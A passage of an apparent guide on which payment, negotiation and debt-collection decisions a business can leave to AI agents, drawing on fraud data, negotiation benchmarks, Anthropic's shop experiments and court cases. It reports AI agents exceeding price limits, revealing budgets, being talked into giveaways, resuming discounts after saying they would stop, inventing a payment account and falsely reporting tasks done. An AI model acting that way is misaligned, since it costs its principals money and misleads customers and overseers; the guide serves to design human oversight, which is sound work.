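The $520 for the instalment plan is right only if the restaurant pays every instalment. If there is a 10% chance that it stops partway, with a little over half the debt unpaid on average, the expected cost rises by $650. But a restaurant that can't pay $12,000 today may pay nothing if Fennick refuses the plan, in which case Fennick gains from agreeing to it. The $900 for the credit limit is an average, and Fennick could lose the full $30,000. Customers who use all of a higher limit are probably also the most likely to default.

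Small changes can add up, just as small payments do. Fennick's 600 restaurant customers buy an average of $40,000 a year each. Giving one of them 30 extra days to pay costs $263 a year, far below any sensible threshold, but giving all of them the same extension costs about $158,000 a year and ties up nearly $2 million in cash. Fennick therefore needs a cap on the total its agent concedes. The software should also compare each change with the terms a person last approved. Otherwise the agent could move a customer from 30 days to 60 in six steps of five days.

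### How fraudsters use a changed account

If a supplier's bank details are changed to the wrong account, Fennick can lose everything it pays that supplier until someone notices. The supplier will probably notice first, when it asks about the missing money, because Fennick's records show the invoices as paid. If the supplier bills $2,500 a week and takes five weeks to complain, Fennick loses $12,500 in five payments, each below the approval threshold.

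A typical fraud of this kind runs as follows:

1. A fraudster breaks into the supplier's email account, or registers a web address that differs from the supplier's by one letter.
2. The fraudster finds out which invoices are due. Someone who can read the supplier's mailbox can also copy its invoice layout and reply within a real conversation.
3. Fennick receives a message saying that the supplier has changed banks, with a letter on headed paper giving the new account.
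4. The agent compares the message with its records. The supplier's name, the order and the invoice number are all correct, so it updates the account.
5. The real supplier delivers the goods and sends its usual invoice. The agent matches the invoice, pays it, and the money goes to the fraudster.

The agent makes its mistake in the fourth step. Clerks made the same mistake long before agents did. This fraud is a form of business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate someone the victim does business with or works for. Victims reported $3 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, second only to investment fraud. Most of that money was sent by wire transfer, according to the security news site CyberScoop. The total has changed little in recent years. Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) gives 21,442 complaints and close to $2.8 billion in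 losses for 2024, an average of about $130,000 per complaint.

These figures leave out unreported fraud. They also include schemes in which no supplier's details change, such as a fake executive ordering a transfer, so the share due to changed bank details is unclear. The FBI's 2025 report is its first with a section on crimes involving AI. According to the law firm Adams and Reese, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, and some of them concerned business email compromise. Victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message, so the true number of cases involving AI could be quite different.

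### Checking a new account

The most useful control is a call-back, in which a person at Fennick phones the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived and asks which account Fennick should pay. A number in the message itself may lead to the fraudster. The call works because the fraudster doesn't control the answer, which is also why the Arup employee's call to head office worked.

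A fraudster can get round this by first sending a new phone number, then waiting a month before asking to change the bank details. Phone numbers and email addresses in supplier records therefore need the same protection as account numbers, though they look less important.

Some banks also compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account. This catches an account that belongs to a stranger, but not one opened by a company with nearly the same name as the supplier. Honest suppliers sometimes fail the check because their trading name differs from the name their bank uses. Fennick should stop when the names differ, but it still needs to make the phone call when they match.

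A waiting period gives the real supplier time to object. Fennick could wait five working days before paying into the new account and notify every contact it has for the supplier, including those who didn't send the request. Sending a $1 test payment and asking for confirmation by email adds little protection, because the fraudster may reply.

These checks should apply whatever the amount, since they cost so little. If 40 of Fennick's suppliers change banks in a year and each call takes 15 minutes at $48 an hour, the calls cost $480. For the supplier that bills $2,500 a week, suppose a call catches 90% of false requests and Fennick would recover only 10% of the money. The $12 call is then worth making if more than about one request in 840 is fraudulent. Exempting small suppliers would save at most a few hundred dollars a year, and fraudsters could easily change a small supplier's account and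 wait for a large order.

The agent can still collect the documents and prepare the change. A person should make the call and save the new account. The sign-off should cover that exact account number, as it does for a payment.

### Walmart's negotiations with small suppliers

Payment terms leave more room for delegation, and Walmart has let software negotiate them for years. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review) reports that the company has more than 100,000 suppliers and that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation, because a buyer's time would have cost more than better terms were worth. Walmart used a chatbot from the start-up Pactum to negotiate with these suppliers (Fortune, 2021).

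Walmart had to specify in advance what it would trade. For example, a supplier that agreed to wait 30, 45 or 60 days for payment instead of 10 might get better termination terms or a chance to sell more. The chatbot then looked for a combination within those limits that the supplier would accept. Pactum's *Capture savings* describes a similar process for the company's current product, in which the customer sets the request and the limits once and the agents negotiate with every supplier.

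In the pilot, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. These figures come from the Harvard Business Review article, as quoted by the conference organiser ProcureCon Supply Chain. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and gained 35 more days to pay. At 8% interest, the extra 35 days are worth about 0.77% of a year's spending, about half the price saving.

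Those extra days cost a small supplier that borrows at 12% about 1.15% of the value of its sales to Walmart, which is more than Walmart gains. Limits that Walmart sets for its own protection don't reflect this cost, although the suppliers agreed to the terms and may have received something useful in return.

The programme has since grown. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's claim that the software negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved an average of 3%. About three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart still used Pactum for payment terms and discounts. Pactum also says that the manufacturer Honeywell, another customer, improved its payment terms by 10%, but does not explain what the 10% measures. None of these figures measure how often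 a person later had to undo something the software had agreed to.

Companies differ on whether a person must approve terms negotiated by AI. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Walmart's software settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement.

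### Models that bargain with each other

Walmart's pilot came before today's language models, which can agree to almost anything in free text. Several experiments have since tested whether such models stay within a price limit set only in their instructions.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate prices for 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against all the others. The buyers' budgets ranged from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. Buyers exceeded their budgets in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model, and sellers went below cost in 0.31% to 7.91%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model since overtaken by much stronger ones, had the worst rates in both roles.

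When budgets were generous, some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, the seller raised the price towards it, and the buyer ended up paying more than the retail price. The average discount was also nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget level than at the most favourable one. Part of that gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Even so, Fennick has good reason to keep its true ceiling in the fixed software check and give the agent only a target, so that the agent can't reveal the ceiling.

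Newer models keep to their limits better. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each against a simulated opponent. No model broke a price limit or another hard rule in more than 2.06% of its negotiations, and seven never did. For each of those seven, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.17%.

An agent can obey its limit and still bargain badly. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven, captured only 19% of the available gain, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%. In a version that included delivery costs and overheads, about a third of GPT-4o-mini's deals lost money. All 13 models also did worse when the opponent's messages gave real clues to its attitude. The researchers attribute this to the models conceding too much to friendly messages and responding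 badly to pressure.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested contracts that set both a quantity and a total payment, where the buyer knew more than the seller about likely demand. In 9,840 negotiations between models, the weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. However, when the strongest models from different developers negotiated with each other, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. Liang and Xu consider an automatic profit check essential for the weaker models. Such a check costs so little that Fennick should run one whichever model it uses.

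Deals that pass a profit check can still differ in how good they are. When selling to other developers' models, Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the gain, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48%. Similarly, if Fennick lets its agent offer payment terms of 30 to 60 days, the agent may give most customers 60 without breaking a rule. Before Fennick delegates a range, it should make sure it could afford to give every customer the most expensive terms in it.

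The company may not notice that its agent is bargaining badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents spent a week trading belongings for 69 of the AI developer's employees and made 186 real deals, worth just over $4,000, with no human sign-off. In parallel test markets, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model got $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Anthropic doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way in the real world. Fennick could check for the same problem by comparing the discounts and extra days its agent grants with those its sales staff used to grant.

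### An AI shopkeeper and its AI manager

An AI agent that runs a shop can give money away in more ways than one that only negotiates a price. In early 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted and give away items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

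For a time, the agent also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. A customer who followed the instructions would have paid the wrong account, even though no fraudster was involved. Fennick can prevent this by having software insert its bank details from a fixed record, so that the agent never writes them.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the AI shopkeeper had newer models and better tools. It also had a manager, another AI agent whose approval it needed for all financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale instead of part of it.

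The shop started to make money, though Anthropic suspects this happened despite the manager. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, and Fennick would take the same risk if it used a second agent as its checker. Fixed procedures seem to have helped more. Before quoting a price, the shopkeeper had to look up the product's cost and delivery time, and it could always see what its stock had cost. It could not pay suppliers itself, so every purchase still went through a person. Anthropic made many of these changes during the same period, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

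The shift from discounts to refunds is a good reason to cap total concessions. If Fennick limits only discounts, its agent can still give an insistent customer store credit or another month to pay. A single monthly cap on the combined cost of all these concessions would reduce such substitutions.

Some of the shop's worst agreements involved very little money. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The contract covered 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260, so no sensible value threshold would have triggered human review. Employees also convinced the shopkeeper that a vote had made one of them its chief executive, the role with the power to approve the shopkeeper's decisions.

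### Which changes the agent can make alone

Under the break-even formula, the agent should decide small, temporary concessions alone. A 15-day extension on one $5,000 invoice costs Fennick about $16 in interest, so a $6 review that catches 70% of wrong extensions saves money only if more than half of the extensions are wrong. The permanent move to 60 days for the restaurant chain costs $26,300 over two years, so the same review saves money if more than about one such change in 3,000 is wrong.

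Fennick might divide the work like this:

| Change | The agent decides | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Due date | Up to 15 extra days on one invoice, once a quarter per customer | Any change to a customer's standing terms |
| Discount | Amounts on a fixed list, if the sale still makes a profit | Any other discount |
| Instalments | Up to three months on debts below $3,000 | Longer plans and larger debts |
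| Credit limit | Increases of up to 10% for customers who have paid on time for a year | Larger increases and every cut |
| Account number, phone number or email address in a supplier's record | Nothing | Every change |
| A type of contract Fennick hasn't used before | Nothing | Every contract |

The once-a-quarter rule matters because a customer who gets 15 extra days every month has in effect moved to 45-day terms.

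A person needs to approve cuts to a customer's credit limit, even though they lower Fennick's risk. A restaurant that suddenly can't order on credit may be unable to replace broken equipment before the weekend, and the restaurant's loss doesn't appear in Fennick's accounts. Shortening a customer's standing payment terms needs approval for the same reason. As with refusing a refund, the customer bears the loss if the decision is wrong.

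There is no safe range for changes to an account number, because one wrong digit can send the whole payment to a stranger. By contrast, a discount of 3% instead of 2% makes the deal only slightly worse.

For the changes it delegates to the agent, Fennick should check every few months where the decisions fall within each range. If nearly every customer who asks for more time gets the full 15 days, customers will learn to ask, and Fennick will have to narrow the range or include the cost in its prices.

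## Contacting customers about debts, refunds and disputes

Fennick can calculate the cost of a new due date before agreeing to it. But a message often costs nothing until somebody acts on it, and the cost may then have little to do with any amount mentioned in the message.

If Fennick's agent tells a shopper that she can return a pan after using it, she may buy the pan for that reason, and Fennick has in effect promised her a refund. If the agent apologises to a restaurant because "our faulty fryer caused the fire", the restaurant's insurer may quote the apology in a claim for far more than the price of a fryer. A warning that Fennick will go to court on Friday can frighten a café owner into paying a bill she had good reason to question. If the warning goes to an inbox she shares with her staff, they also learn that she is in debt.

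A message can affect how long a creditor has to sue. The period is usually a few years, but in many US states it starts again if the debtor pays part of the debt or acknowledges it in writing. If the agent persuades a customer to pay $50 towards a $9,000 debt that is too old to sue over, Fennick may regain the right to sue for the rest. The same rule can work against Fennick if the agent writes "we know we still owe you $6,000" to a supplier, because that may acknowledge an old debt on the company's behalf.

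The apology and the warning contain no dollar amount to check against an approval threshold. In the message about the expired debt, the threshold would apply to the $50.

### The chatbot's promise at Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes these events.

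The website's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare for bereaved relatives by applying "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But its answer linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline and Moffatt could not agree on a refund.

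Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know which part of the website to trust.

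He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone inaccurate information that they reasonably rely on and lose money by. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (The two fares add up to C$10 more than the total in the decision, so the damages seem to be C$10 too low.)

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada weakened its case by relying on contract terms it never produced. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so readers can't tell from the decision whether the chatbot used a language model.

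A refund of $651 would fall well below Fennick's $2,860 threshold. But a lower threshold on refunds wouldn't have helped Air Canada, because its staff did consider Moffatt's request and applied the airline's policy. By then Moffatt had already relied on the chatbot's wrong answer and flown. If 500 travellers had done the same and lost as much, the airline would have owed them about C$325,000.

### When a message becomes a regulated act

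Some messages carry legal duties whether or not anyone relies on them. The main US law on debt collection is the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, and a federal rule called Regulation F sets out its requirements in detail. Both mainly apply to companies that collect consumer debts for others. Fennick collects debts owed to itself, and the restaurants that owe them are businesses, so it falls outside these rules on both counts. If it sold cookware to households on credit and hired an agency to collect late payments, the agency would have to follow the rules.

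| Event | What US rules require | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls about one debt | No more than seven calls in seven days, and none for seven days after a conversation, to stay within the presumption of compliance | Debt collectors |
| A consumer disputes a debt in writing within 30 days of receiving the collector's notice | Collection of the disputed sum stops until the collector sends verification | Debt collectors |
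| A consumer reports a wrong electronic transfer | An investigation within 10 business days, or usually up to 45 days if the bank credits the money provisionally | Banks and others holding consumers' accounts |
| A call to a mobile phone in an artificial voice | The person's prior consent, except in emergencies and a few other cases | Almost any caller |

The limit on calls works like a cumulative cap, counted separately for each person and each debt, but it isn't absolute. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a collector that stays within both numbers is presumed not to be harassing the person, and one that exceeds either is presumed to be. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, gives examples of how to count calls in its guidance. Software can count calls more reliably than a busy office if two copies of the agent don't phone the same person at once.

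Disputes are harder for software to handle because the company's legal duty starts with what the customer says or writes. A written dispute can arrive by email or through a website if the collector accepts messages that way, and the customer doesn't have to use the word "dispute". A bank's customer can report a wrong transfer by phone. If the bank's agent treats "I never sent that $300" as a question about a statement, the period of ten business days still starts, and the bank may miss the deadline without knowing about it. The deadline is the same for $30 as for $30,000. Regulators amend these rules, so a company should check the current text before it programs the deadlines.

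John McNamara, a former CFPB official who helped develop Regulation F, warns in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in Debt Collection* that AI-written messages create additional risk if the system doesn't recognize the legal significance of what a consumer says. McNamara now works for a company that sells automated messaging to collection agencies, but he is particularly cautious about AI agents that make outgoing calls.

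The rule on artificial voices does apply to Fennick, because it covers calls to mobile phones about business debts as well as household ones. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) notes that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or for up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. Calling the mobiles of all 600 restaurants once without consent could therefore cost Fennick $300,000, even if the average overdue invoice were $200. A restaurant that put a mobile number on its credit application has probably consented to calls about its account, but the number may now belong to someone else.

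UK rules give more weight to the customer's circumstances, and they bind lenders as well as collection agencies. The FCA expects firms to show forbearance to borrowers in arrears, which can mean suspending interest or accepting smaller payments for a time. Firms must also look for signs of vulnerability, such as illness or bereavement. In England and Wales, a person with problem debts can apply through a debt adviser for a 60-day "breathing space", during which creditors must stop most interest, charges and enforcement. Creditors must also stop asking for payment of the debts covered, so an AI agent can break the rules by sending one automatic reminder, even for a debt of £20.

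### AI and human debt callers in China

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and human callers at a large Chinese online lender. Both phoned borrowers who had missed a payment and tried to get them to promise to pay.

Under its own rules, the lender left nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal outstanding to AI callers permanently, and transferred larger ones to people by the sixth day. Borrowers just below and just above 300 yuan should be much alike, so a sudden difference in repayment at that cutoff is probably due to the type of caller.

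The other comparison was a randomised experiment on larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time. The lender assigned half of a random sample to AI callers until the fifth day and to people from then on. People handled the other half throughout.

The table shows how much less the lender collected when it used AI, in yuan per 100 yuan overdue, adjusted for late payment.

| Days overdue | AI callers kept the debt | AI callers first, people from day 6 |
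|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | About 5 | 0.7 |

In the randomised experiment, the shortfall reached 12 yuan on day 5 and fell to 2 yuan by day 10, so human callers recovered most of it soon after they took over. A small gap remained a year later. Borrowers the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments.

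When a human caller was inexperienced or first called on a weekend, collections were also lower at first, but the difference disappeared within days. Choi and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because even those human callers were much more effective than the AI, and a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

Promises may explain part of the gap. In the first conversation, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a human collector, and those who did promise an AI were less likely to keep their word. Human collectors also called more often, but that seems to account for only a modest part of the shortfall on day 2.

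These AI callers were primitive by current standards. The lender introduced them in 2018, and the records cover 2021 to 2023. The software sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, in a voice that borrowers could easily tell was synthetic. If a borrower shouted or complained about the calls, the software moved to its closing words. A current language model could understand the complaint, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how an agent deployed in 2026 would perform. Borrowers' reluctance to feel bound by a promise to a machine might persist even as the technology improves.

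The lender's methods would also cause trouble elsewhere. On the second day, human callers phoned each borrower about six times and AI callers about five. At that rate, either would exceed the American seven-call limit by the next day. Some calls went to borrowers' parents and colleagues. The AI suggested that people who couldn't pay should borrow from family or friends, and it told those who denied owing anything to think back over their borrowing. Higher repayment doesn't mean that borrowers were treated better.

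The figures companies have released for newer AI callers don't settle how those systems compare with people. Cline (2026) reports in *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* that the South African collector Nutun's AI agent made more than 1.8 million calls in one month and collected almost R7 million, which is less than R4 a call. Nutun gave no figure for human callers working on similar debts, and Cline doesn't mention complaints.

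*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes live tests of five AI support agents at the digital bank Nubank. Customer satisfaction with four of them was within about ten percentage points of satisfaction with expert human staff. The gap was larger for the fifth, which handled debts. The AI agents hand off cases they can't handle, so the two groups of customers may not be comparable.

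Even if a reviewer at the Chinese lender had approved every word of the script, borrowers would still have heard a machine. A company should therefore have a person contact some customers directly, not just approve the text.

### Triggers that don't depend on an amount

Fennick can base approval on what has happened in a conversation or what a draft message says. The table lists five such conditions, which apply regardless of the amount.

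| Trigger | Example | What the agent may do at once | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer raises a dispute | "Half of those pans were dented" | Acknowledge it and stop reminders for that sum | Deciding what the customer owes and resuming reminders |
| The customer shows signs of hardship or vulnerability | "I'm in hospital until June" | Stop reminders and offer a call | Any further request for payment |
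| A message mentions legal action for the first time | A draft says Fennick may sue | Nothing | Sending the message |
| An offer falls outside the approved range | A draft allows six instalments where the limit is three | Offer three | Offering six |
| The agent can't be sure who is writing | A reply comes from an unfamiliar address | Ask the sender to use a contact already on file | Any message that mentions the debt |

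Fixed software can enforce some of these. It can compare an offer with the approved range, check the recipient's address against Fennick's records, and hold any draft containing a word such as "court" or "lawyer". Recognising a dispute or a sign of hardship takes interpretation, so a model has to do it, and it will miss some. A button marked "I don't think I owe this" would let customers report a dispute in a form that needs no interpretation, though many will still use their own words.

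Fennick should set the model to raise a trigger even on weak signs of a problem. A false alarm leads to a $6 review and perhaps delays a reminder by a day, while a missed dispute can lead to weeks of demands for money that nobody owes. Someone should also read a random sample of the conversations that set off no trigger. If a sample of 300 contains no missed dispute or hardship, the share of all such conversations that contain one is probably below 1%.

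The trigger for offers matters because models that concede too much on prices may do the same on debts. *EmoDebt* (2025), a paper on emotion in debt negotiations, cites an earlier finding that language models tend to concede more than human negotiators. The finding appears to come from *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), which used simulated debts. Its annotators, five engineering graduate students and two finance professionals, also took part in the comparison with human collectors, so that comparison is a weak guide to how experienced collectors would behave.

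Where no trigger applies, Fennick can still restrict what the agent writes. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues built a Thai debt-collection caller whose model chooses what to say from a catalogue that the client has approved (57 entries in a typical case), rather than composing sentences itself. Other software inserts details such as the amount from the client's records. The caller also has to confirm that it is speaking to the debtor before it can look up the account. The catalogue is equivalent to an allowlist because a lawyer can read every sentence the agent could say.

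An approved sentence can still be wrong in context. For example, a system may tell a debtor "Your payment is overdue", but telling her sister would be an unlawful disclosure. After training on randomised procedures, the model handled 40 of 43 scripted test calls correctly, up from 15. An audit of the specifications used for both training and testing found 11 defects, three of which the tests couldn't detect. Software could check only 8 of the 35 rules in a typical procedure. The model received the other 27 as written instructions, which have the same weaknesses here as they do for payments.

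If a message needs approval, the approval should cover its exact text and recipient, just as approval of a payment covers the amount and the account.

### One café's overdue invoices

Ruth owns a café that owes Fennick $1,900 on two invoices. When the invoices are three weeks late, the agent emails a reminder to the address on file, stating the amount shown in Fennick's ledger. No trigger applies, so nobody reviews the email.

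The reply comes from a personal email account. The writer says he is the café's new manager and asks for a full statement. The agent doesn't confirm that the café owes anything, though he may well be telling the truth. A member of staff phones the café on the number in Fennick's records, and Ruth says he works for her and is allowed to see the account.

Two days later she writes that a $640 mixer "never worked properly". The agent treats her message as a dispute, even though she doesn't say she disputes the invoice or refuses to pay. It stops reminders for the $640 but still accepts payment for the rest. The finance manager finds a note from the delivery driver about a damaged box and cancels the charge, which leaves $1,260.

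Ruth thanks her, adds that a burst pipe has closed the café for a month, and asks to pay over six months. The request goes to a person because the agent may agree to only three months and because the closure is a sign of hardship. The six-month plan would cost Fennick about $29 in interest. The finance manager agrees to it and personally tells Ruth.

After four instalments, Ruth stops paying and doesn't answer two reminders. The agent drafts a letter saying that Fennick will start legal proceedings within seven days. Ruth now owes $420, and the finance director has no intention of suing over it. US debt collectors may not threaten action they don't intend to take. That rule doesn't bind Fennick here, but the director sees no reason to bluff. She also doesn't know why Ruth has stopped replying, and Robodebt's letters showed what can happen when an organisation draws conclusions from a person's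 failure to reply. She deletes the threat and asks someone to phone Ruth.

These steps take about an hour of staff time, or $48, which is noticeable on a debt of this size. Most late customers pay after a reminder or two and never set off a trigger. Under the $2,860 threshold, though, the agent would have handled everything alone, including the threat to sue.

### Customers who want a quick answer

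Review makes customers wait, which may be hard for someone with a money problem. Ruth has to tell her landlord this week whether she can pay the rent, and a shopper whose refund is missing may need the money for groceries. Many would rather get an immediate answer from software than wait until Monday for a more carefully considered one.

Customers can't always tell when an AI system has given them a wrong answer. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice systems on simulated calls about energy bills and payment plans. The simulated caller considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54%) had failed. A caller might hear "your payment is recorded" but be unable to check whether the system had recorded it, or for how much.

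That rate is much higher than an ordinary helpline should expect. Meyer and colleagues chose difficult tasks, most with three or four requests in one call, and added background noise to many of them. They also counted a call as a failure if the agent got any required step wrong, so some callers on failed calls received most of what they had asked for. Meyer and colleagues work for Veris AI, whose platform ran the simulation. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge an agent by how satisfied its customers sound.

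In 99% of calls, the systems did not open an account before verifying the caller, but they made the correct account changes in only 55%. Code blocked access to customer records until verification succeeded, while the model chose which changes to make.

Gupta and colleagues also observe that a company can usually raise overall customer satisfaction by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to staff, although it then resolves fewer cases automatically. In that situation, the company's objection to human review is mainly the cost of wages.

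Fennick can shorten the wait by answering in parts. The agent can reply within seconds that it has stopped the reminders and that a named person will respond by noon tomorrow. Stopping reminders needs no approval because it does Fennick little harm and they can be resumed later. If nobody responds by the deadline, the reminders should stay off and the case should move to someone else. None of this helps much if Fennick has one finance manager and 80 cases in the queue, so it has to include these reviews in its staffing plans.

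Some answers don't need a reviewer if the agent displays the company's existing text instead of writing its own. Moffatt couldn't have waited a day for a human reply, because the first flight left the day after the grandmother's death. Air Canada already had the correct rule on its website, and a chatbot that displayed that rule would have answered just as fast as the one that wrote its own version.

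## Who bears the loss, and when the law requires a person

Air Canada had to pay for its own chatbot's mistake, but who bears the loss is less obvious when the agent works for the customer. Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent to buy a stand mixer for no more than $300, and it buys one for $900. The shop is honest, the mixer works and nobody has stolen anything. She gave the agent her payment details and permission to buy, but not at that price. Who bears the extra $600 depends on how she paid and whom she asks for the money.

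### Claims against the bank

If the agent used her debit card or bank account, a US federal rule called Regulation E limits her losses from electronic transfers made without authority. But under the official commentary in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a person a card or code, and permission to use it, is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission, unless the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The agent can buy the mixer before she knows the price, so she would notify the bank too late.

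The commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples, and the rule defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but this probably doesn't help the shopper. If the agent is just her tool, she made the transfer herself. If she gave her details to the company that runs the agent, that company is an organisation, and it exceeded its permission.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's own conduct makes others believe that the person may use the card. The commentary in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* again makes the cardholder liable when someone exceeds the authority given, and the shopper benefited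 by getting a working mixer, so the $50 limit wouldn't apply.

A company can create apparent authority by paying bills without objecting to them. In a ruling published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court considered charges that an employee named Moore had made on her employer's American Express card. Both sides agreed that she had neither actual nor implied authority, but the court held that her employer had given her apparent authority by continuing to pay the statements without objecting. A company that pays its AI agent's card bill every month without reading it may similarly weaken its position if it later disputes the charges.

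Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's note from June 2026, explains that a shopper who paid by credit card can also dispute a purchase she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If her dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss. If the shop were Fennick, it could lose a $900 sale despite filling the order exactly as it received it. Large merchants can shift this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

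Business payments and all wire transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly the same form. Suppose Fennick lets its agent pay a supplier $300, and the agent instructs the bank to send $900. Fennick and the bank will usually have agreed on a security procedure for checking that instructions are genuine. Under the Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, the instruction then binds Fennick "whether or not authorized" if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith.

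Fennick has little chance of escaping this rule. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 8.4A-203. Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders*, it would have to prove that the instruction came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through Fennick's systems or access details. Whether Fennick was at fault doesn't matter. It could still ask the supplier to return the $600 overpayment.

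Article 4A gives Fennick a reason to register its limits with the bank. Besides following the security procedure, the bank must comply with any written instruction restricting which payments it may accept, if the instruction arrives in time and doesn't conflict with their agreement. If Fennick has told the bank in writing to refuse payments above $300 from the agent and the bank sends $900, the bank can't rely on the security procedure to make Fennick pay. Fennick can't make that argument if the $300 limit exists only in its own software.

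Fennick can also weaken its own position. If the bank offers a reasonable procedure in which a second person approves every payment, but Fennick chooses a quicker one and agrees in writing to be bound by it, the law treats the quicker procedure as reasonable. Fennick then bears the loss from any wrong payment that passes it.

Banks are now writing similar terms for consumers. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that Wells Fargo's terms, effective 24 November 2026, treat everything an agent initiates as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027 are similar, although the bank says it won't let outside agents log in. Citigroup and Charles Schwab also block outside agents. Letting agents log in with customers' passwords is a security problem because banks can't tell them apart from the customers. But banks also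 have a commercial motive, because agents could move idle savings to accounts that pay more interest. One estimate puts the cost to banks at $47 billion a year.

These terms may not hold if a fraudster takes over the agent. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or code from the consumer through fraud, and consumers can't waive their rights under the law it implements. It is less clear whether a fraudster who plants instructions for the agent but never sees the code has "obtained" it.

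### Claims against the agent's provider

Goodwin considers the law on who bears a loss largely settled between a user and a bank, but not between a user and the company that provides the agent. The statutes don't cover disputes between the user and that company, so courts would have to apply general principles of contract and agency law to the facts, including what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

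The mixer should be an easy case if the provider's records contain a $300 maximum. It becomes harder if the shopper said "around $300, but get a good one". In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight within every limit the traveller set, but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

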